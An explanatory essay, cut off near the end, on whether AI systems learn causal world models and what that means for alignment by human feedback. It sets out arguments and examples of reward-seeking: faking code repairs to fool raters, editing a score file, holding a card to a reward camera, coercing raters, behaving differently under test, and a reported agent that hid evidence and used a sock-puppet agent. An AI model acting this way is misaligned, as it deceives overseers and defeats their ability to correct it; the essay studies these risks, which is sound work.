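# Whether AI systems learn causal world models, and what this means for alignment by human feedback

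## What are causal world models and feedback-based alignment?

A causal world model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict how its surroundings would behave if someone intervened to change them, not just how they usually behave. Feedback-based alignment steers an AI system toward what people want by scoring its outputs, using human judges or a program standing in for them, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Causal world models raise a worry about this method, because a system that is good at learning causes might work out what causes its scores. The cause is somebody's judgment, including any mistakes, and that judgment doesn't always match what the person meant to reward.

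### Prediction and intervention

Suppose a researcher has records from many weather stations. X = 1 means a station is at high altitude, and Y = 1 means it is cold there. Half the stations are high, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Of the high stations, 80% are cold, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8, where the bar means "given that". Of the low stations, 20% are cold, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. In a hundred stations, that makes 40 high and cold, 10 high and warm, 10 low and cold, and 40 low and warm. If we know only that a station is high, the odds that it is cold are four to one.

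Suppose we now move a randomly chosen station up a mountain. This is written do(X=1), meaning that we set X to 1 from outside rather than observe that it is 1. If altitude causes temperature, the chance of cold after the move is 0.8. If temperature caused altitude, the move would not affect temperature, and the chance of cold would stay at 0.5, the rate for stations in general. The two causal explanations therefore give different values for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), even though both fit the hundred records perfectly.

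The arithmetic comes from a general rule, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out in their review of the field. Each causal story splits the joint probability into one factor per variable, and each factor gives that variable's probability in light of its causes:

- X causes Y: P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)
- Y causes X: P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

An intervention on X deletes the factor for X and keeps the other factors unchanged. Setting X to 1 therefore reduces the first line to P(Y | X=1), which is 0.8, and the second to P(Y), which is 0.5.

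We know which causal direction is right for mountains, but that knowledge isn't in the records. Swapping the labels X and Y leaves this table unchanged, so no statistical method could find the direction from these numbers. Real data sometimes contain subtle asymmetries that help reveal the direction. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014), the source of the altitude example, tested methods that look for such asymmetries on 100 real pairs of variables. One of the best methods picked the right direction about 63% of the time, give or take ten points, compared with 50% for random guessing.

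Those methods also assumed that no hidden third variable was driving both X and Y. If one is, Y again stays at 0.5 when we set X, even though the two are as strongly correlated as ever. More records of the same kind don't help, but an experiment does, as does outside knowledge about which causal explanations are plausible. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, presumably because aptitude drives both. No number of such records would justify telling a struggling student to work less.

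In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. Changing X from outside can then change Y even while every other variable in the graph stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If someone instead holds the flame at low, say with kerosene and a match, the meat will be rare even with the knob set to high. This intervention breaks the arrows into the flame but keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat. A causal model describes which variables influence which, well enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside.

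The difference starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose the weather service reassigns its stations by lottery so that nine in ten are at high altitude. If altitude causes temperature, 80% of high stations are still cold, and 74% of all stations are now cold. If temperature caused altitude instead, only half of the high stations would be cold. A change like this between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later is called a distribution shift. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, treat many such shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data. Their theorem links adapting to these shifts with having a causal model. Some shifts don't fit that description, such as a change in which cases get recorded.

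### World models

"World model" is a looser term. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), formally defines it as a learned predictor that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and returns probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. The survey finds that some researchers require only this predictor, while others want a general simulator that can answer what-if questions.

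Engineers often build the predictor into robots and game-playing programs as a separate part. Nobody builds one into an ordinary language model, so if it has a world model, that model formed during training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a test for such a model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* It must be possible to compute a fact about the world from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) with a simple function, but not to compute the same fact directly from the input with an equally simple one. They illustrate this with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

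This modest standard requires only that the network represent the current state of things, even if it can't work out what an action would do. Li and colleagues regard a full causal model as a much stronger finding. They also decline to infer a world model from accuracy. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

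A world model, in the broad sense, is whatever lets a system predict how its surroundings behave, and it may or may not be causal. Even a predictor that takes actions as inputs may not be causal if it learned from records of other people's actions. Trained on the student records, for example, it would forecast better grades after less work. For Lange and Kording, a model is causal if it distinguishes "Y given that X happened" from "Y given that someone made X happen". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) instead uses "world model" to mean a model that recovers the hidden process behind its data. For a system trained on human ratings, that process includes the people who gave the ratings.

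### How a language model is made

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that did come next, and training adjusts the network to raise this probability across an enormous collection of documents. A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning, which uses the same objective on sample questions with good answers, gets the model to reply. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022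 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later training recipes.

Good sample answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or safety no single answer is the correct one. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The next step therefore collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them, a network that predicts which outputs human raters prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model with the final layer swapped for one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a prediction about the rater:

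P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 50% when their scores are equal and 80% when the first scores about 1.39 higher. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons, which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the model.

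The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. The formula also doesn't require r to represent the quality of the answer, although it is natural to read r as quality seen through noisy and subjective judgments. If raters reliably favored longer answers, a reward model that scored length would fit their choices very well.

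Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes behavior more likely when it earns a high score. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model gives each whole answer one score, and an update shifts the language model toward the answers that scored well. When the scores come from human judgments or from a model of them, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In symbols, training looks for the policy π (the language model's probabilities over answers) that maximizes

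E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy moves away from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect; Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

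For some tasks a program can do the grading, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on a piece of code. Use of this variant has grown quickly. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made it famous, took about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 2.8 million of pretraining, by Lambert's figures, and reinforcement learning's share has risen since. Several recipes from 2026 train specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. The main parts of training haven't changed. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, OpenAI credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In the accompanying system card, it lists the grading during reinforcement learning among the things it improved to make the model better aligned. The grader is whatever assigns the score in training, whether a person,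 a reward model or a test program.

### A repair and its score

Take a coding assistant in training. A booking program crashes when a customer picks 29 February, and the assistant returns some changed code with a paragraph of explanation. A rater looks it over and gives it a score. The designers want repairs that work, and that is the intended target, the thing they meant the ratings to stand for. What they get is the end of a chain:

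the repair works (or doesn't) → what the rater sees → what the rater believes → the recorded score

The fluency of the explanation also affects what the rater sees, experience and tiredness affect what the rater believes, and the labeling guidelines affect the score. The rating process consists of all these causes and effects, from the output to the recorded number.

Feedback can diverge from the target at each link in the chain. The assistant might make the program skip its date check only for 29 February 2028. The demonstration would then run without crashing, and the rater would see the same screen as after a real repair, but the crash would return in 2032. In another case, the screen might show a warning that the rater scrolls past because the explanation sounds confident. A rater might also correctly believe that the repair works but mark it down because the guidelines penalize long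 answers. A reward model adds more errors because it has to predict what raters would have preferred among repairs that no rater has seen. An automatic test shortens the chain by removing the rater's beliefs, but it covers only the dates that somebody thought to test.

Suppose the probabilities are the same as in the weather-station example, but Y = 1 now means that the repair works and X = 1 that it looks right to the rater. The arrow now runs from Y to X. Of the repairs that look right, 80% work, so rewarding the look seems sensible. But the assistant can raise its score in two ways. If it learns to make every repair work, do(Y=1), then 80% of its repairs will look right. It could also learn to control the look directly, do(X=1), by polishing the explanation and hiding the warning without changing the quality of the code. Then all of its repairs will look right, but only half will work.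 Faking scores higher in this toy case. In practice, a convincing fake may well be harder to produce than a working repair, and which is easier will vary from task to task.

Whether a trained assistant would take the fake route depends on several things that discussions often conflate. One is whether the system internally represents whether the repair works and, separately, whether it will look right to a rater. Li and colleagues try to make this kind of question about a network's internals testable.

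A network could represent both whether a repair worked and whether it looked right, yet not infer which one the ratings depend on. If nearly every repair in training did both or neither, the ratings alone would provide little evidence of which it was.

Systems with the same beliefs can pursue different goals. An assistant that believes its scores depend on how good a repair looks might use this like any other fact, for instance to predict a rater's verdict when someone asks, and go on writing repairs that work. Or it might choose its actions based on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Bad behavior can also arise without such beliefs. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the score, and Lange and Kording note that some forms of it produce well-adapted behavior in systems with no explicit internal model. An assistant could therefore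 pick up the habit of making broken repairs look good without representing a rater anywhere.

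## Why would a system that learns causes infer the rating process behind human ratings?

Some researchers expect that a system good enough at finding causes will work out how people produce its ratings, including the mistakes they make, and that training will then lead it to seek high ratings rather than what the ratings were meant to measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of the idea in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly has to predict the errors too, so it will forecast high scores where people mistakenly give them. Yudkowsky attributes this to the environment and not to any particular AI, because as long as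 people err in regular ways, the most accurate account of their answers includes the errors.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, to explain item 20 of the list, which Tyre hadn't understood. One of Wentworth's everyday examples is a day at a theme park. He might spend 95% of the day waiting in line, but the lines make up perhaps 30% of what he remembers. The number of roller coasters would therefore predict his rating of the day better than a minute-by-minute record of how he felt.

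The idea predates Yudkowsky's list. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) reviewed a failed attempt to design an AI that learns a human concept from examples. Steiner concluded that the explanation that always fits the examples best is "the things the humans would give as examples". Under that explanation, a plastic strawberry counts as a strawberry if it fools the people choosing the examples. Steiner expected the difference from the intended concept to show only once the AI was very smart and working outside its training conditions.

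### The argument in five steps

Tyre and Wentworth's exchange yields an argument with five steps:

1. **Capable systems find the causes of their data.** Predicting well in many situations takes a model of whatever produces the observations, and skill at building such models is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.
2. **The cause of a score is the rating process.** A working repair raises the score only by way of what the rater sees and believes, so an accurate model of where scores come from has the rater in it.
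3. **Training shapes motivation through the same generalization.** Reinforcement learning doesn't leave the assistant with a thousand separate habits, one for each repair it submitted. It leaves a goal that covers new cases, and the system arrives at that goal with the same abilities that let it explain the scores.
4. **Where ratings and the intended target differ, training favors ratings.** A broken repair that the rater approves earns the reward. A sound repair that the rater dislikes doesn't.
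5. **Pursuing ratings hard ends badly.** A system with enough power and enough options can find ways to get high ratings that have nothing to do with good repairs, including taking control of the ratings.

Wentworth defends all five steps, though he says step 3 is an assumption of his model. He thinks a capable system would form something close to the human concept of happiness, even without labeled examples, so he doesn't expect it to misunderstand people. But a system can have a concept without aiming at it. In any training case where the ratings don't match happiness, the system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings, so he expects training to direct its planning toward them.

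Yudkowsky accepts only part of this. Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* amounts to step 2 and a conditional form of step 5: if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what the raters reward, the raters would die. He also accepts step 1, since he holds that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions and so corrects them. Item 18 contains much of step 4, because it lists deceiving or replacing the operators among the ways to produce a high reward. He disagrees with Wentworth about step 3. According to item 16, even long training on an exact objective doesn't make that objective the system's goal. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans mostly don't try to maximize it. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects a trained AI to end up pursuing some alien concept, neither happiness nor ratings.

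Wentworth points out that item 20 is compatible with an AI that trains on labeled examples of happy and unhappy people, then makes people happy and never cares about the labels. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that outcome, but he needs his other items to rule it out.

Tyre accepted steps 1 and 2. He came to accept step 4 as well, but said his intuitions "are still not convinced", mostly because of step 3. On step 5, he first asked why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth replied that a modest error would be fine if it were the same size everywhere, but that the problem is situations where human ratings are wildly wrong. Whether a system models the raters is a separate question from how often it would reach those situations and how much damage it would do there.

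### What fifty bad approvals are worth

Some arithmetic shows how strongly ratings can favor step 2. Suppose the coding assistant submits 1,000 repairs, and a rater approves or rejects each one. In 950 cases the repair is what it appears to be, and the rater judges it correctly. The other 50 repairs look good but fail, and the rater approves all 50. Two hypotheses about the rater are:

- W: the rater approves repairs that work, with a 5% chance of a random error each time.
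- L: the rater approves repairs that look as if they work, with a 1% chance of a random error each time.

Each hypothesis gives some probability to the thousand verdicts that the rater actually reached. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, measures the fit, and values closer to zero are better. W gets 950 verdicts right and 50 wrong, while L gets all of them right:

ln P(verdicts | W) = 950 · ln 0.95 + 50 · ln 0.05 ≈ −198.5

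ln P(verdicts | L) = 1,000 · ln 0.99 ≈ −10

These numbers are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The gap of about 188.5 nats is about 272 bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favor of L. A reasoner who started with even odds on W and L would end up favoring L by roughly 10⁸² to one. Changing the error rate wouldn't help W, because 5% is already the rate at which it fits best.

Most of the gap, about 215 bits, comes from the 50 bad approvals. The rest comes from the ordinary cases, where L can predict the ratings with more confidence. L explains the bad approvals better because they follow a pattern. If the rater had made 50 errors at random, unrelated to how the repairs looked, L would explain them no better than W does.

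Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the prior odds, which are how plausible each hypothesis was relative to the other before any verdicts came in. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description, so W could still come out more probable if its description were more than 272 bits shorter than L's. That is 34 bytes, the length of the phrase "what a busy reviewer would believe". For a system starting from nothing, an account of human eyesight and gullibility would surely be longer than that, though an account of working software would be long too. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about people and their mistakes, and may be able to refer to a reviewer's beliefs in few bits. The extra length also counts only once, while the evidence keeps growing. Another thousand repairs with the same proportion of bad approvals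 would bring the evidence for L to 544 bits.

Suppose instead that the rater is perfect. She tests each repair on every date in the calendar, so nothing broken ever looks right to her. "Works" and "looks as if it works" then agree in all 1,000 cases. With equal error rates, the two hypotheses fit equally well, and would even after a million cases, so only the prior can decide between them. Tyre asked Wentworth whether the problem would go away if raters were omniscient. Wentworth answered that it roughly would, since training would no longer push toward ratings. But it would remain undetermined whether the AI's goal ended up being happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, and the two could still differ after training.

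A third hypothesis is that the rater approves repairs that work, with listed exceptions. Listing the 50 bad approvals one by one gives this hypothesis no advantage, because picking out 50 cases from 1,000 takes about 282 bits, slightly more than the 272 bits saved by the better fit. But if all 50 repairs use the same trick, skipping the date check only for the date in the demonstration, one short clause covers them all. The hypothesis that the rater approves repairs that work or use the date trick then fits as well as L and may be just as simple.

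The hypothesis with exceptions and L, the model of the rater, make different predictions about new cases. Suppose a repair stops the crash by silently deleting the customer's booking, which no rater has yet come across. L predicts approval as long as the rater can't see the deletion, while the hypothesis with exceptions predicts rejection. An assistant that had learned the exceptions would have one bad trick but otherwise a sound idea of what earns approval. But each new kind of trick that raters fall for adds a clause to the list of exceptions, while L stays the same length. The raters' mistakes must therefore be varied, not just numerous, for L to be the better explanation.

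The argument so far describes an ideal reasoner that considers W, L and the exceptions and weighs them fairly. Training, however, adjusts a network in small steps and may never reach L. The arithmetic fits the reward model better than any other part of RLHF, because the reward model's only task is to predict the rater, and a model that learned W would predict the rater less accurately than one that learned L. Tyre wondered whether it would help to have people score a fixed collection of outcomes, so that no AI gets practice at fooling them. He then saw that an AI trained against the resulting reward model will learn to game that model instead.

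### Predicting the labeler or sharing the concept

Because the prior matters so much, it also matters what "simple" means for a learning system. Paul Christiano, who later helped invent RLHF, considered a version of this question in his 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*. He imagined two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would give. The other connects videos with descriptions in roughly the way a person's brain does, so it shares the person's concept of an apple, for example, and doesn't need to model the person.

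The two systems agree on ordinary videos but may differ on a video of a written message that offers $100 to whoever classifies the video as an apple. The system that predicts the labeler may answer "apple" if it expects the labeler to take the money. The system that shares the concept of an apple has no reason to, since there is no apple in the video. A powerful search for the video most certain to get the label "apple" would find bribes and threats if run on the system that predicts the labeler. If run on the other system, it should find something closer to fruit, although a learned concept can also have odd gaps.

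Christiano thought that the kind of search would affect which system it finds. A search for short programs tends to find the one that predicts the labeler, while a search for small circuits tends to find the one that shares the concept. A short program can run for any length of time, so it can simulate everything that goes on in a labeler's head. In a circuit, every operation adds to the size, and simulating a whole person takes far more operations than recognizing an apple.

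Neural networks don't fall neatly on either side. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which resembles a circuit, but many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this loosens the limit. Nor does predicting a labeler require a full simulation. A few rules of thumb, such as "reviewers rarely scroll down", might capture most of the predictable errors at very little cost. The 272 bits would then favor a crude model of the rater over none at all. (The system that predicts the labeler is an early relative of the human simulator, which answers questions by predicting what an evaluator would believe.)

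Christiano has since become much more alarmed. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, hosted in Toronto by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports, and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His worry is partly about ratings. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives AI an incentive to score well rather than to help people, and systems are learning to game the grading.

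Field also retells Christiano's main example, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the human maintainer got in the way, it hid the evidence and set up a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. The agent treated a person's beliefs as a cause it could influence, much as step 2 describes. But the maintainer wasn't rating it for training, and we can't tell from this episode whether training on ratings produced the behavior.

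Better grading would reduce the number of bad approvals. According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### Which part of the process would the system pursue?

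"Looks as if it works" is still a vague description of what a system would aim for. A screen, a person's beliefs and a database all come between a repair and its recorded score, and the system could take any of them to be "what produces my ratings". Wentworth sketches three possibilities.

In the first case, the system models a hypothetical person who gives a thumbs up or down to a few snapshots of the world, taken at certain places and times. It then perfects what those snapshots would show and does anything at all with the rest of the world. In the second case, it models the actual raters in their building, and Wentworth imagines it locking them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. In the third case, it targets the place in the software that records each press, so it takes over the software and fills the database with approvals. He considers this the luckier outcome, but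 adds that the system might go on to cover the universe with such databases.

For the coding assistant, the milder equivalents would be a flawless demonstration of broken code, a reviewer under pressure to approve, and an edited score. Without tampering, all of these targets correspond to the same approvals, so training data can't distinguish them, just as a perfect rater's verdicts can't distinguish W from L.

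Tyre objected that training would punish such behavior. An AI that put people in suits during a simulated test would get a terrible score, so an AI that does it later must have come out of a training process that didn't work at all. Wentworth answered by tracing the system's reasoning. By assumption, the system has a detailed model of its own training, including the simulation. It predicts that if it put the simulated people in suits, the real raters outside the simulation would mark it down. So it leaves the simulated people alone, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to this choice. After training, it meets the real raters and reasons in the same way. This time it puts them in suits, because it predicts that doing so will produce excellent ratings.

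The system in this story never lies or waits for a better opportunity, and Wentworth notes that the story works even if the system optimizes only for its reward in the current episode. The designers hoped the penalty would teach it "don't coerce people", but it learned "don't do things that real raters will mark down", which also fits every simulated test.

The story assumes a system that can tell a test from real use, which was a more speculative assumption in 2023 than it is now. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in one of his Toronto lectures that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. His remarks support the assumption, but they leave open whether a system that can recognize a test also has ratings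 as its goal.

Tyre's second doubt was about the order of learning in training. Early on, a system has no clear model of the rating process. It learns that particular things are bad, such as stabbing or shooting people, and perhaps that harming people is bad in general. Only later can it model how the scores arise, and Tyre questioned why this later idea should replace the earlier one. He noticed that his hope depended on the system generalizing only to a limited degree. An AI that didn't generalize at all might learn not to stab people with one kind of knife but see nothing wrong with using another, while one that generalized fully would treat every lesson as evidence about its raters. He hoped training would stop somewhere in between, at a rule like "don't violate people's bodies".

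Wentworth replied that a system is general roughly to the extent that it works by modeling the world and searching for plans rather than by instinct. He thought people are a mix of both and may be a poor guide to AI. He called this a very rough claim. Tyre wasn't sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him and he guessed it was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Neither had evidence that could settle the point. By the end, Tyre thought he understood the argument and "maybe" accepted it, though he still expected things to turn out strange in ways he hadn't predicted.

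### A formal version

Wentworth's story depends on how a particular system happens to generalize. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) look for a more general result in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyze what an idealized agent would come to believe if it learned about its goal from what it observes.

Their main example uses a box that is always right. It displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards with either of two models:

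- The distant model, μ_dist: the reward is the number on the box.
- The near model, μ_prox: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

As in the perfect-rater case, the two models make identical predictions as long as the camera has a clear view of the box, so the agent can't tell them apart just by watching. But it can also write a 1 on a card and hold it up to the camera while the box shows 0.3. The near model then predicts a reward of 1, and the distant model predicts 0.3. The agent gets 1, because the reward comes through the camera. Holding up the card is an intervention, like moving a weather station up a mountain, and it distinguishes two models that fit the same records. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

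So even a grader that never makes a mistake isn't enough if the agent can change the score that gets recorded. A coding assistant with access to its own score file could run the same experiment by changing one entry and seeing what happens.

The conclusion rests on several assumptions. The agent has to be at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses, or the near model might never occur to it. It has to plan sensibly under uncertainty and understand the value of an experiment. It can't start with a strong bias toward the distant model, since an agent almost certain of that model would see no reason to try the card. And it has to lose little by running the experiment, whichever model is true, as it does when it only holds up a card for a moment.

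Getting from there to a disaster takes two more assumptions. The first is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably find a way to secure its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this fails for simple systems with only a few restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complicated actions possible. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents in any winnable contest. In an essay reposted by Startup Daily, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans.

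The card experiment refutes the distant model only if the agent accepts every number it receives as genuine reward. The agent could instead decide that its real goal is the state of the world, that the box reports on it, and that the card has spoiled the report, just as someone who holds a match under a thermometer doesn't conclude that the room is hot. This is "works, with listed exceptions" in another form, and the experiment can't refute it either. Cohen and colleagues describe a "fundamental ambiguity" in the agent's data about its goal, which is a weaker claim than a proof that the agent must choose the near model. Because the data are ambiguous, the agent's choice of model depends heavily on the assumption about bias, just as it depended on the prior for W and L.

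Another reply is to build the agent differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) describes designs in which tampering with the reward doesn't help the agent achieve its goals. In one of them, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. Rewriting that function to give everything top marks wouldn't make a future score any higher by the current one, so the agent has no reason to do it. This doesn't contradict the argument about the agent with the camera, because that agent still has to learn what its reward refers to, while this one already has a reward function to judge by. But the design doesn't correct a bad reward function. If the function came from fitting ratings and amounts to L, the agent will protect it and go on producing repairs that look right.

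Cohen and colleagues discuss five other ways to avoid this problem and have concerns about each. A myopic agent cares only about reward in the near future, so it has less incentive to carry out a long plan to secure the camera. An imitator copies what people do and doesn't plan for reward. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range, instead of taking the best action it can find, so it rarely does anything extreme. A risk-averse agent might leave the card alone because it is unsure of the consequences. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers people's goals from their behavior, which avoids the reward signal but makes the agent depend on its model of how people make mistakes.

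Ordinary RLHF also differs from the camera setup in that a language model in training usually can't read its score. It can't hold up a card and watch the number change, so anything it learns about its grader has to come from other sources, such as its pretraining text, the instructions in its prompts, or the effects of past scores on its behavior.

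## Does accurate prediction or robust action require a causal model?

The argument about ratings starts from the claim that capable systems find the causes of their data. For language models, the best-known case for this claim is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Yudkowsky asks what it would take to predict the next word of everything on the internet. Much of that text depends on events outside it. A scientific paper's results section depends on how an experiment turned out, and a news story on what happened that day. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the "causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

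Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A system that has read only the product has to factor it to predict the primes. The task therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the predictor has become as intelligent as the writers. Predicting a mistake can also be harder than making it, as Yudkowsky had already argued about raters.

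Paul Christiano replied in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that GPTs are predictors and would be much smarter than people in the limit, but noted that the loss, the error that training reduces, doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions. A model might work out how a news story will end and use this to predict what the journalist writes. Or it might have learned to copy the steps of human reasoning, and so reach correct conclusions for the same reasons people do.

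Christiano suggested asking a model how the story will end, separately asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through, and comparing the forecasts. If the second request produces better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from reproducing human thought. He guessed that each request would work better in some respects. He also expected AI to transform the world long before it got near the limit, so he thought only experiments could settle how real systems predict.

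The difficulty of doing a task perfectly also reveals little about a system that is far from perfect at it. In an example from the same discussion, you play rock-paper-scissors after seeing an encrypted version of your opponent's move. Winning every time would require breaking the encryption, but a system that wins a third of its games is just playing at random. A later reviewer of the post argued similarly that Yudkowsky had shown that language models are trained on a prediction task, but not that the trained network is a predictor in any deeper sense.

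Another participant divided human errors into systematic and random ones. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to simulate the process that produces it. Random errors are hardly worth predicting, because doing so would take enormous effort for little gain. If that is right, a language model might predict that a reviewer will miss a warning by reading the screen as a hurried reviewer would, without a separate theory of reviewers.

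### Accurate and wrong about causes

As with the students' grades, a predictor can do very well on its training data and still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose 90% of people want ice cream when they are in the sun and 10% when they aren't, whatever they are wearing. In the training data, 80% of people in shorts are in the sun, so 74% of people in shorts want ice cream. A predictor that sees clothes but not weather learns this figure, which is the best possible prediction from clothes alone for those data. In a rainy town full of joggers, where only 20% of people in shorts are in the sun, the predictor would still give 74%, but the correct figure is 26%. If an ice cream seller acted on the prediction by handing out free shorts, sales wouldn't change.

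Some researchers call this problem causal confusion and argue that more data of the same kind won't fix it, even if some of the data come from the rainy town. Without labels for the places, the predictor still learns one average for all of them.

A large language model has more information than this predictor. It may be able to infer the weather or the place from other words in the text. Its training data also includes textbooks, reports of experiments and ordinary conversations about why things happen. People learn most of their science this way too, without repeating the experiments. The critics reply that a model can reproduce what people write about causes and still rely on unreliable correlations in its own predictions. It might explain correctly that shorts don't cause hunger for ice cream, but still use shorts to forecast ice cream sales. And when it guesses at a hidden variable, passive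 records may not show whether the guess is right.

Accurate prediction on familiar data doesn't require a causal model. The case for needing one is stronger when a system has to keep making good decisions after its circumstances change.

### Decisions that survive any change

As Richens and Everitt point out, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing, so the theorem doesn't prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, although people often cite it as proof. Richens and Everitt set out to prove a less ambiguous result.

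Their agent makes a single decision, D. The environment is a set of variables joined by a causal graph. The agent sees some of these variables, chooses D, and receives a utility U, which depends on D and on some of the variables. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible choice. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then decide well with no chance to practice.

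Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a new ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To keep making good decisions, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The interventions can fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant, or apply any other rule that depends only on the variable's own value. They can also be random mixtures, such as "fix X with probability 0.3, otherwise fix Y". All of these make sense whichever way the arrows in the graph point, so the proof doesn't assume the causal structure it is supposed to recover. There are three theorems:

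- Theorem 1: if the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects U.
- Theorem 2: if its regret is never more than δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may go missing.
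- Theorem 3: conversely, a correct causal model is enough to find the optimal decision after any such intervention, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. A slightly wrong model leads to slight regret.

Theorems 1 and 2 rest on two assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Forecasting meets this assumption, since a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The second is that no single way of deciding is best in every possible environment. Otherwise, an agent could always decide the same way and would have nothing to learn.

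The theorems also hold only for "almost all" environments. Suppose X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and expected utility depends only on the average. Then changing X never changes the best decision, so the agent's decisions carry no information about X. This exception requires the numbers that define the environment to balance exactly, which would have probability zero if we drew them at random from a smooth distribution.

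### Reading probabilities from choices

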